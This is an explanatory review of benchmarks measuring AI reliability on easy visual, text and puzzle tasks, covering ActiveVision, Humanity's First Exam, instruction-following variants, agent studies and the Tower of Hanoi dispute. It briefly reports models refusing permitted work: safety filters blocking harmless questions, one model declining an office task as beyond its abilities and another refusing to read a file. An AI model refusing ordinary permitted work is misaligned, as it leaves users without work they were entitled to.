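GPT-5.5 did best of the models, with nine right answers (10.6%), but it scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5.9%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4.7%. Claude Fable 5, which led many tests of reasoning and programming at the time, scored 3.5%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 2.4%. The people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per question. They made no mistakes on the traversal tasks, where the models did worst.

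Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only one of ActiveVision's 25 traversal questions, although Gemini had done well at tracing lines on BabyVision. Success at simpler tracing evidently doesn't carry over to ActiveVision, where the routes are long and run through realistic textures, and several tasks require a full list of what the route passes.

### More thinking and the typical mistakes

More thinking helped very little. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's effort from none to the maximum, the cost per question rose almost a hundredfold and accuracy rose from 2.4% to 10.6%, a gain of seven questions. Claude Fable 5 did no better at 31 times the cost. With no thinking, GPT-5.5 also scored 2.4% without the pictures, so they made no measurable difference at that setting.

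In the counting tasks, wrong answers tended to be too low, and the shortfall grew with the number of things to count. Three of the traversal tasks require listing everything along a route in order. The models usually went wrong in the first or second step, and none completed a route in any of the 18 test runs, which covered several models and levels of effort.

In two tasks that involved naming the parts that differed between two pictures, the models mostly reported no difference. Extra reasoning made GPT-5.5 less likely to report any difference, real or false. Without thinking, it missed 73% of the real differences and reported a false one 21% of the time. At medium effort and above, it missed all the real differences and reported no false ones.

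### Agents that wrote their own vision code

A model could avoid some of this work by writing a program to analyse the picture. Zhang and colleagues tested three coding agents, which let a model write code, run it and inspect the results, including enlarged sections of the picture.

| Model | Without tools | As a coding agent | Agent's traversal score | Agent's cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
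| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5% | 50.6% | 10 of 25 | $7.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6% | 37.6% | 1 of 25 | $2.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4% | 24.7% | 3 of 25 | $4.23 |

Claude Fable 5 went from three right answers to 43, probably because it is better at programming than at looking. The agents did best on the matching and comparison tasks, where a program can cut out a template and measure how well it fits each candidate. They solved 43% to 66% of those questions. None of the agents ever counted the tangled loops correctly. The agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question, about 25 times as long as the people.

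The agents failed in two main ways. Their code often misread realistic textures, and they then didn't notice the mistake.

One question asked for the number of enclosed regions in a network of beads and strands laid on cobblestones. For a connected network with *V* points and *E* links that don't cross, Euler's formula gives

enclosed regions = *E* − *V* + 1

The network had 68 points and 77 links, so the right answer was 77 − 68 + 1 = 10. The GPT-5.5 agent chose the right formula, but its code failed to distinguish parts of the network from cracks between the stones. The code found 56 points and 67 links, so the agent answered 67 − 56 + 1 = 12.

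In another case, a Claude agent had to find which two openings of a hedge maze were connected. Its code classified a shadowed piece of hedge as path, so it found a route between two openings that were really separate. The agent drew this route over the picture, looked at it, and concluded that it never crossed a hedge. A person would probably have seen the mistake at once.

This complicates the explanation based on fixed tokens. The agents often looked again, making 18 to 26 image-related tool calls per question on average. The model got fresh tokens from each new view but still overlooked errors. Zooming in evidently isn't enough if the model doesn't know where to look or misreads what it finds.

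### How much the scores show

The test has only 85 questions, so GPT-5.5's score of 10.6% is compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 19%, and Claude Fable 5's 3.5% with a rate of about 1% to 10%. The ranking of the models is therefore uncertain. Scores on single tasks are even less certain, since a model that can solve 30% of a task's questions will get all five wrong 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The gap between models and people is much too large to be due to chance.

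Three participants are too few to estimate how people in general would do, but enough to show that the questions have clear answers. Their results also suggest that GPT-image-2 did not often add a loop or break a line while redrawing the pictures, since people's answers would then have disagreed with the recorded ones more than 4% of the time. The tasks are easy but not instant, as half a minute is longer than most people would need for the car-wash question.

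Zhang and colleagues gave credit only for exact answers, so a model that counted 11 when the right number was 12 got no credit. This can make a fairly good model look much worse than it is. A model that gets each step of a route right 90% of the time will complete only 53% of six-step routes (0.9⁶). But strict marking can't account for the traversal scores, because the models had usually gone wrong after a step or two.

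Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of active observation, but poor perception of single details or the realistic textures could produce many of the same errors. Testing the models on the plain drawings as well would help to separate these explanations.

### Questions that students collected

Programs generate ActiveVision's pictures, and its tasks are based on theories of human vision. Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected a less artificial sample for *Blind-Spots-Bench*. They asked students on a graduate AI course in October 2025 to propose five questions each that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots got wrong. They then removed duplicates, questions that models solved easily and questions that were too hard for people. Of the 235 questions left, 43 are about a picture.

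On those 43, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 66.9% over four attempts and GPT-5.5 averaged 58.7%, at medium thinking effort and without tools. On the text-only questions, they scored 83.3% and 84.0%. Models were particularly weak at counting. On 21 questions about the number of things in a picture, the best model was right 57% of the time, and many scored between 30% and 40%.

These scores are far higher than those on ActiveVision, though the students' questions were also meant to be easy for people. ActiveVision's tasks all require careful scanning, tracing or comparison, while the students' questions are more varied.

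Newer models did better than older ones. GPT-5, which was available when the students wrote their questions, scored 37.8%, about 21 points below GPT-5.5. Some of that improvement probably comes from how the students selected questions. They kept those that the chatbots of October 2025 had failed, which lowers those models' scores, so a later model with different weaknesses would score higher even if it were no better overall.

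Many of the failures were also intermittent. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 64.5% on the picture questions but answered 83.7% of them correctly at least once in four attempts. Like Tang's trick questions, the picture questions have no human baseline.

About 84 other questions ask for a picture instead of a written answer. The best image generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, satisfied 54.8% of these requests. The researchers give a five-legged dog as an example of something these systems have difficulty drawing, so unusual numbers of legs cause problems in drawing as well as in counting.

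### Attempts to improve perception

Better image encoders would help if the visual tokens lack detail. BlindTest gives some reason to doubt that this is the main problem, because encoders from 2024 already captured the information needed for its tasks. But those tasks use simple shapes, which require little detail, so the result may not apply to a long rope among shadows.

Changes in training have produced larger gains, although it is hard to tell which change was responsible. Between ByteDance's Seed1.8 and Seed2.0 Pro, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 60.6% on BabyVision and from 62.0% to 77.4% on the altered pictures. Extra training aimed only at perception has helped less, improving accuracy by about 11% on a set of 2,612 computer-generated questions about basic visual skills.

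Some methods make a model record what it sees as it works. ByteDance Seed reports that "thinking with tracking" raised Seed2.0 Pro's accuracy on TOMATO, a test of motion in videos, from 59.9% to 65.3%, compared with 95.2% for people. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath et al., 2026) found that GPT-6 Astra counted better with tools that let it point to each object before adding them up. The tools raised the cost of its answers by only 4% to 20%, whereas raising its thinking effort could multiply the cost by up to 13, sometimes for a small gain. A general model can also pass part of the task to a specialised one, for example by having it outline each object before the general model counts them.

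Tools can introduce new errors. When Santelmo and colleagues let models run code on the text-only questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nine points but GPT-5.4 lost five. In the failures the researchers examined, the code was often right, but the model had mishandled the input, for example by miscopying text.

### Newer models

The published ActiveVision results cover models released up to mid-2026, so they don't include GPT-6 Astra or the Gemini 4 models. Other tests suggest considerable progress since then. Rasheed and colleagues compared six models on 55 visual benchmarks, including BlindTest, BLINK, BabyVision and the altered pictures, and combined the results by ability.

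| Ability | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in flat images | 79.3% | 96.0% | 95.8% |
| Telling similar things apart | 70.0% | 86.1% | 96.5% |
| Counting | 69.6% | 82.7% | 94.0% |
| Recognising what is in a picture | 71.5% | 77.0% | 98.9% |

GPT-6 Astra was well ahead of Claude Fable 5 and matched people on one of these abilities. The averages could still hide a task it nearly always fails. They could also make it look worse than it is in ordinary use, because the researchers preferred benchmarks on which current models still do poorly. Gemini 4 Neon scored 91.0% in November on five common vision tasks with real-world images (Roboflow, 2026).

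Questions that require drawing a conclusion from what is visible remain much harder for models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) contains 522 questions about photographs and short videos, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why someone has stopped running after a bus. Three reviewers had to approve each question, and any that a sharper close-up made obvious were discarded. Twenty people averaged 93.1%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% at its highest effort. Letting models manipulate the pictures with tools narrowed the gap but did not close it.

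Guo and colleagues had excluded questions that tested only perception, but they still traced 53% of the models' failures to misjudging something visible, such as an object's size or the direction it was facing. Another 41% came from wrong guesses about things the picture didn't show, and only 5% from faulty reasoning. In Humanity's First Exam, visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers.

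## Humanity's First Exam: getting easy questions right every time

A model that answers an easy question correctly five times out of six can answer it, but someone who relies on the model for thousands of similar questions will get many wrong answers. Most benchmarks don't show this unreliability, because they report average accuracy or count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Kelly and colleagues designed Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, to measure how often a model answers every version of an easy question correctly on every attempt.

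### Building the prompt families

The researchers began with social-media posts showing leading models making elementary mistakes. From these and other examples, they identified 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, sorting a list or noticing that a question refers to something that never happened. They then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong.

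The researchers also tested each question four times on five models (two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI) and kept only the questions that at least one model got wrong at least once. This left 321 questions, which they call seeds.

The researchers expanded each seed into a prompt family by adding variants meant to change the surface of the question but keep its logic. In one family, the seed shows coloured lettering and asks for the colour of the second letter in every word. The variants use new pictures and ask about the third letter, every vowel, or the second consonant of each word. Each variant also had to cause an error in at least one model, this time out of seven. The researchers dropped six seeds for which they couldn't write four such variants, then filtered the rest.

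| Filter | Families left |
|---|---|
| The seed and four variants had each caused a model error | 315 |
| At least three of four people solved the seed | 251 |
| A review found no serious ambiguity, wrong answer or change of logic | 136 |

The review removed more families than the human test did, which shows how hard it is to write easy questions without faults. Finally, the researchers removed one variant from each family, either one the review had flagged or a redundant one that models usually got right. The finished test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four, of which 79 families include pictures and 57 are text only.

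### From pass@k to family pass^k

Each model attempted every prompt six times. If *c* of *n* attempts are right, the accuracy on a single try is pass@1 = *c*/*n*. Two other measures describe what happens over *k* attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them is right, and pass^k is the chance that all of them are. To estimate these, imagine choosing *k* of the *n* recorded attempts at random:

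pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, which is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. With six attempts and *k* = 4, the possible scores are:

| Right answers out of six | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 100% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 100% | 6.7% |
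| 3 | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The family versions combine the four prompts *j* = 1, …, 4:

family pass@*k* = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pass@*k* of prompt *j*)

family pass^*k* = ∏ⱼ (pass^*k* of prompt *j*)

Family pass@4 is therefore the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts, four per prompt. Family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right.

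Suppose a model gets three of the prompts right six times out of six and the fourth right five times. Its average accuracy is 23/24, or 95.8%. Its pass^4 is 1 on the first three prompts and C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15 = 1/3 on the fourth, so its family pass^4 is 1/3.

A model that is right five times in six has a (5/6)⁴ = 48% chance of four right answers in a row, and its estimates average out to 48% over many prompts. That estimate may look too harsh on its own, but the same model will sometimes get all six attempts right and score 100% on a prompt.

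### How 18 models scored

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models without tools. The table shows the best five and three others, each at its highest thinking effort.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
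| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Some of that drop is expected because a model must get all 16 attempts right. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across attempts, its family pass^4 would have been 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. It scored 92.4% because its errors were concentrated on a few prompts.

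Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points below it on family pass^4. Part of this gap came from Anthropic's safety filters, which blocked 1.6% of Claude's responses to the harmless questions and lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from prompts that it got right on only some attempts.

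Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail these questions for lack of ability, because the top models' family pass@4 is between 99.3% and 100%. That measure is very lenient, since a model passes a family if it can do only one of the four prompts. But allowing GPT-6.2 Astra four tries at each prompt instead of one raised its single-prompt score by only 0.1 points, so it must have failed about 11 of the 544 prompts nearly every time. It may well lack the ability to answer those, or some of them may have faults that the review missed.

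Most failures affected only part of a family. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any error had errors on just one of the four prompts, often the same prompt for different models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant produced 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three prompts together produced only 11. This suggests that the errors came from a particular difficulty in the variant and were not random. People might find the variant harder too, but the human raters saw only the seeds.

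Visual errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Most were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). In 8% of the wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or solved a familiar version of the question instead, as models did with altered riddles. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was only off by one or had only one wrong element.

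Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models being tested, assigned these causes. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the classification, the two models agreed on the cause in 84% of cases and attributed almost the same share of errors to vision. A greater limitation is that the percentages mostly describe weaker models. The two lowest-scoring models produced a third of all the wrong answers, while the top five together produced 9%. Still, pictures were also a weakness for most of the best models. For example, Gemini 4 Neon's family pass^4 was 97.5% on mathematics and symbols but 77.3% on vision.

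### What thinking effort changes

Kelly and colleagues also ran the models at low thinking effort. The table shows how family pass^4 changed between low effort and the highest setting tested.

| Model | Mathematics and symbols | Vision | All families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% → 98.3% | 83.7% → 90.2% | 74.3% → 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% → 96.0% | 84.3% → 81.7% | 68.7% → 86.9% |
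| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% → 97.5% | 81.8% → 77.3% | 86.8% → 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% → 97.5% | 66.8% → 69.9% | 63.1% → 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 62.4% | 65.5% → 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43.9% → 85.3% | 35.9% → 55.7% | 35.3% → 67.6% |

Extra thinking helped greatly with tasks such as reordering letters or obeying an unusual restriction on the answer, probably because the model could write out the steps and catch mistakes. Averaged over all 18 models, family pass^4 rose by 28.5 points on questions about following restrictions but by only 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. Thinking also did little for the models in ActiveVision. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was an exception, gaining 20 points on vision. The small declines on vision are probably noise, since the test has only 51 vision families.

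Some of the variation arose because "low effort" meant different amounts of reasoning for different models. At that setting, Gemini 4 Carbon generated an average of 29 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Gemini 4 Neon generated 787. Raising Neon's average to 9,852 tokens brought no measurable gain, probably because the low setting already allowed most of the useful reasoning.

A little thinking often improved scores a lot. Gemini 3.6 Flash's family pass^4 was 8.0% with no thinking, 36.6% at low effort and 44.7% at high effort. A developer could therefore prevent many text errors with low-effort thinking, but would need a different remedy for most visual errors.

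### How people did

Four people attempted each seed. They could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but not a calculator, a search engine or copy and paste. On the 136 seeds in the final test, they answered correctly 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute. The best models, given a single try, scored 96% to 98% on the whole set of seeds and variants. The comparison is reasonably fair even though people saw only the seeds, because the leading models scored about the same on seeds and variants.

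If anything, 90.8% overstates how well people do, because the researchers calculated it from the same answers they had used to remove every seed that fewer than three people solved. On all 315 candidate seeds, people were right 80.3% of the time.

Nobody measured a human family pass^4, so people might also show some of the same gap between one-off and repeated success. If a person had a 90.8% chance of being right on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, they would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because errors tend to cluster on particular questions. Claude Opus 5.5, with similar accuracy on one try, had a family pass^4 of 63.0%, compared with the 23% that independent errors would give.

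This affects which of the models' errors count as competency failures, though it doesn't make any of them acceptable. An error on a seed that one of the four people got wrong meets the definition less clearly than an error on a seed that everybody solved. Kelly and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on the 86 families whose seeds all four people had solved. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.0 to 80.6 points across the models, almost the same as the 7.6 to 80.1 points on the full set. This result gives no sign that borderline questions produced the gap, but agreement among four people is a limited check, since a question that people get right 85% of the time would pass it about half the time.

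People and models also tended to struggle with different things. Across 19 skills, the rank correlation between their accuracies was −0.64, meaning that the skills people found harder were generally the ones models found easier:

| | People, candidate seeds | Models, final seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and symbols | 76% | 98% |
| Vision | 84% | 83% |

The two columns cover different sets of seeds, so only the order of the categories is comparable. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did badly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest skills for people. Difficulty concordance therefore doesn't hold here, and someone who judged a model by what people find hard would trust it in the wrong places.

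The way the researchers collected questions may have strengthened this pattern. Models of mid-2026 were already good at simple text problems, so text questions that models still got wrong may have had to be more intricate than picture questions, which would make them harder for people too. The correlation is good evidence about these questions, but weaker evidence about how people and models compare on text and pictures in general.

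Humanity's First Exam attributes 244 of the 248 wrong human answers to mistakes by the raters rather than faults in the questions. For example, when a question asked about an event that had never happened, three out of four people named a real treaty. A question that misleads most people isn't easy, even if it is clear, so the filter removed such seed questions from the final test.

### The effect of choosing questions that models had failed

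Every seed and variant had already caused at least one model error, so the scores do not measure how often models fail on ordinary easy questions. Suppose questions of this kind make up 1% of what people ask, and a model gets 96% of them right and makes no other mistakes. Its overall error rate would be 0.01 × 0.04, or one error in 2,500 questions. Nobody knows the real share, and it will depend on what a person uses the model for. Someone who often asks about crowded pictures will see far more errors than someone who asks for recipes.

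As with the students' questions in Blind-Spots-Bench, selection lowers the scores of the models used to choose the questions, which could exaggerate the progress of later models. But it doesn't seem to explain most of the progress at OpenAI. The researchers didn't use GPT-5.6 Sol to choose questions, yet its family pass^4 was 54.2%, only slightly above the 51.7% of GPT-5.5, which they did use, and far below GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

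Comparisons between companies may be less fair. Of the seven models used to select the variants, three came from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models inherit some of their predecessors' weaknesses, the test would contain more questions that are hard for Gemini and Claude models than for GPT models. Kelly and colleagues point out that 16 of the 18 models were released after data collection ended, but those models could still have inherited weaknesses.

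The selection of questions matters less for the main finding that models can score above 95% on a set of easy questions and still fail many families when they have to be right every time. But the size of the gap is specific to this set. Keeping a question after a single error in four attempts would have favoured questions that models answer inconsistently, and removing variants that models usually got right made families harder.

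The researchers kept 108 of the families private so that developers cannot train on them, and they expect to need new questions as models improve. Google is offering $50,000 in prizes in a three-week public contest to find more tasks that leading models get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Like the existing questions, any that come from the contest will have been selected because models fail them.

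### Persistent errors, varying errors and the value of averaging

The split between prompts that a model always fails and prompts that it sometimes fails resembles the one in *The Hot Mess of AI* between bias (consistent errors) and variance (inconsistent ones). The basic relation is

error = bias² + variance

Consider a prompt that a model gets right with probability *p*, and score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is *p*, which is 1 − *p* short of perfect, and the scores vary around it with variance *p*(1 − *p*). The relation becomes

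1 − *p* = (1 − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

If the model always fails (*p* = 0), all of its error is bias. If it is right five times in six, the error of 1/6 consists of 1/36 from bias and 5/36 from variance, so variance makes up five sixths of the error. This simple version treats all wrong answers alike, so a model that gives a different wrong answer every time would count as purely biased, but it would not under a measure that compares the answers.

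*The Hot Mess of AI* reports that errors on easy questions become more consistent as models in the Qwen3 family grow. Humanity's First Exam gives only weak support for this trend. When GPT-6.2 Astra got a prompt wrong in at least one of four tries, it got it wrong in all four more than four fifths of the time. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the share was about a third, but for GPT-6.2 Sol, the second-best model, it was only 38%.

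The distinction between bias and variance matters because averaging *E* independent answers to the same question divides the variance by *E* but leaves the bias unchanged. *The Hot Mess of AI* confirmed this with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by averaging its stated probabilities over up to 32 attempts at graduate-level science questions.

For a question with a short answer, a developer can take a majority vote instead. Suppose a model is right five times in six, its attempts are independent, and its wrong answers are always the same. A vote among three attempts is right with probability

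(5/6)³ + 3 × (5/6)² × (1/6) = 92.6%

and a vote among five is right 96.5% of the time. If the model is right only one time in six, the same calculation gives 7.4% and 3.5%, so voting makes things worse. If it is never right, voting changes nothing.

On Humanity's First Exam, voting across repeated runs could at best remove the half of the shortfall that varies between runs. It would barely help GPT-6.2 Astra, which almost never got a prompt right on a later try after failing it. It also doesn't suit many tasks in which a model takes actions, because an action such as sending a payment can't be repeated five times and put to a vote.

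### Instructions with small changes

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied a similar problem with written instructions. They started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For each prompt they added nine variants: three with different wording, three with an extra instruction that doesn't conflict with the original, and three with a slightly different requirement or task. A model passes a group only if it satisfies all ten prompts, a measure the researchers call reliable@10.

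| Model | Original prompts | All ten in a group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% |

Part of the drop again comes from having more chances to fail. If GPT-5 had passed each prompt with an independent probability of 95.9%, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time, but it did so more often. Rewording alone hurt performance less than the other changes. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions in 90.4% of groups, compared with 86.5% for the versions with an extra instruction.

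Unlike Kelly and colleagues, the researchers ran each prompt once, so they measured variation between prompts but not between attempts. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Some of the requirements are not easy for people; few writers, for example, could produce a text of about 450 words without counting.

One remedy the study tested was asking two Qwen models how confident they were of following an instruction, but their answers predicted success barely better than chance, with AUROC scores of 0.52 and 0.55. Fine-tuning a small model on related prompts made it more reliable, while fine-tuning on general instruction data made it slightly less so. More reasoning usually helped, though it made one model worse.

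The most effective remedy was to generate several answers and let a program choose one that met the requirements. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3 4B overtook Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model and the best open one in the study. This works better than voting because only one of the answers has to be right. But it needs a reliable checker, and while a program can count words, it can't easily confirm how many mugs in a picture have no steam.

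### Reliability in agents and routine work

Small failure rates do more harm when a model has to complete a long series of steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. One benchmark, GAIA, had 165 tasks involving web browsing and files. The other, τ-bench, simulated airline customer service, and the study used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times and also received five reworded versions of the instructions.

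The researchers found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months, although accuracy had risen substantially. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool failed or returned data in a different format, but many were still sensitive to harmless changes in wording. The agents' stated confidence had become more accurate on average, but on GAIA it had not become noticeably better at separating the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

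Their measure of consistency differs from pass^k. If an agent succeeds on a share *p̂* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p̂* − 1)²

Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. They chose it to separate reliability from ability. But an agent that improves from no successes in five attempts to four out of five falls from 1 to 0.36, even though it has become much more useful. Slow progress in consistency may therefore partly reflect agents beginning to succeed at tasks they used to fail every time. Pass^k doesn't have this problem, because consistent failure scores zero.

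The tasks were also harder than those in Humanity's First Exam, so many of the agents' failures would not count as competency failures. The results cover two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each.

*Beyond accuracy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a routine office task. Each model was given a medical exam with 60 questions and asked to make a table of details about each question, such as its type, score and chapter. Each did this three times through its ordinary website. The median accuracy on completed runs was 99.2%, with a question counted as correct only if every detail was right. When failed runs counted as zero, the median fell to 66.7%.

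Three models made no mistakes on the runs they completed but failed to complete at least one run. GLM-5.1 refused to read the file once, Gemini 3.5 Flash twice declined the task as beyond its abilities, and Kimi K2.6 ran out of permitted tool calls. Some of these failures came from the service around the model, which Humanity's First Exam leaves out, but they matter just as much to a user who needs the table. With only three runs per model, each model's failure rate is very uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all three runs without a mistake, but a model that fails one run in five would do the same about half the time.

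## The Tower of Hanoi dispute and what a wrong answer proves

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that leading reasoning models failed completely once simple puzzles grew past a certain size. They took this as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning, while critics blamed the test. Much of the argument was about how far a wrong answer can show that a model lacks an ability.

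### Four puzzles and a collapse

The best-known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the *n* − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes

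*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1 moves

Five discs need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping red and blue checkers along a row and rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and let Claude and the DeepSeek models generate up to 64,000 tokens. A program then replayed each list of moves, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

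On the smallest puzzles, the conventional models matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored about zero on large ones. Claude with thinking was nearly perfect with five discs, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles and practically none with nine.

Near the point of collapse, the models also generated less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when the prompt included a complete solution procedure, they failed at about the same puzzle size.

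### Length limits and impossible puzzles

The paper drew wide press coverage and a quick series of rebuttals. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, compared it to the many trick questions that had already exposed failings in language models. The most detailed rebuttal discussed here is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which Claude Opus wrote.

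Lawsen argued that the models had reached their output token limit, or had stopped early to avoid reaching it. At about ten tokens per move, a solution takes about 10,000 tokens for ten discs, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. Only the last exceeds the limit. The limit can therefore explain failures with 13 or more discs but, as Lawsen acknowledges, not with eight. Lawsen suggests that models cut their answers short even when they have tokens left, and cites one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

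Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper and removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight discs and around move 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten. This is a good answer to Lawsen's suggestion, because a model that only shortened its list would have made correct moves until it stopped.

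Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve those cases. The revised paper covers only up to five pairs. The researchers maintain that their conclusion stands because most models failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. The models nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen admits running too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from its training data. Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for not allowing tools, since they wanted to test whether the models could carry out the steps themselves.

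### Follow-up experiments

Asking for a few moves at a time should have helped if length was the problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to do this, starting each request from the position the previous one had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling with as few as four discs. The copies mostly made legal moves but got stuck in loops.

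In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) had a model make one move at a time with a tool that returned the new position. This didn't delay the collapse either. The model seemed to settle into a fixed pattern of play at each puzzle size, and succeeded only if the pattern happened to suit the puzzle.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable River Crossing puzzles, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. It had little difficulty with three pairs and a boat for two, the 11-move puzzle that the models Apple tested had mostly failed, so not all reasoning models of the time shared that failure.

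*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a much weaker model, the small, conventional GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the puzzle with 20 discs. The system made all 1,048,575 required moves correctly. It called the model for one move at a time, supplying the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept calling the model until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

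If a single answer is right with probability *p* and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins by *k* votes with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, voting selects a wrong answer about once in a billion steps, so the whole million-step solution has no errors about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, a model with that accuracy would almost never complete a million steps without an error. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. They were nearly but not entirely so, and one difficult step took 18 rounds of voting.

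The experiments gave the models different kinds of help. Apple's extra test supplied the procedure but left the model to keep track of the discs through one long answer. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues supplied the position but not the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues supplied both, and even before voting their model made only about one error in 1,000 moves. These results suggest that models could make individual moves but, without help, struggled to choose a consistent strategy and keep track of a long solution.

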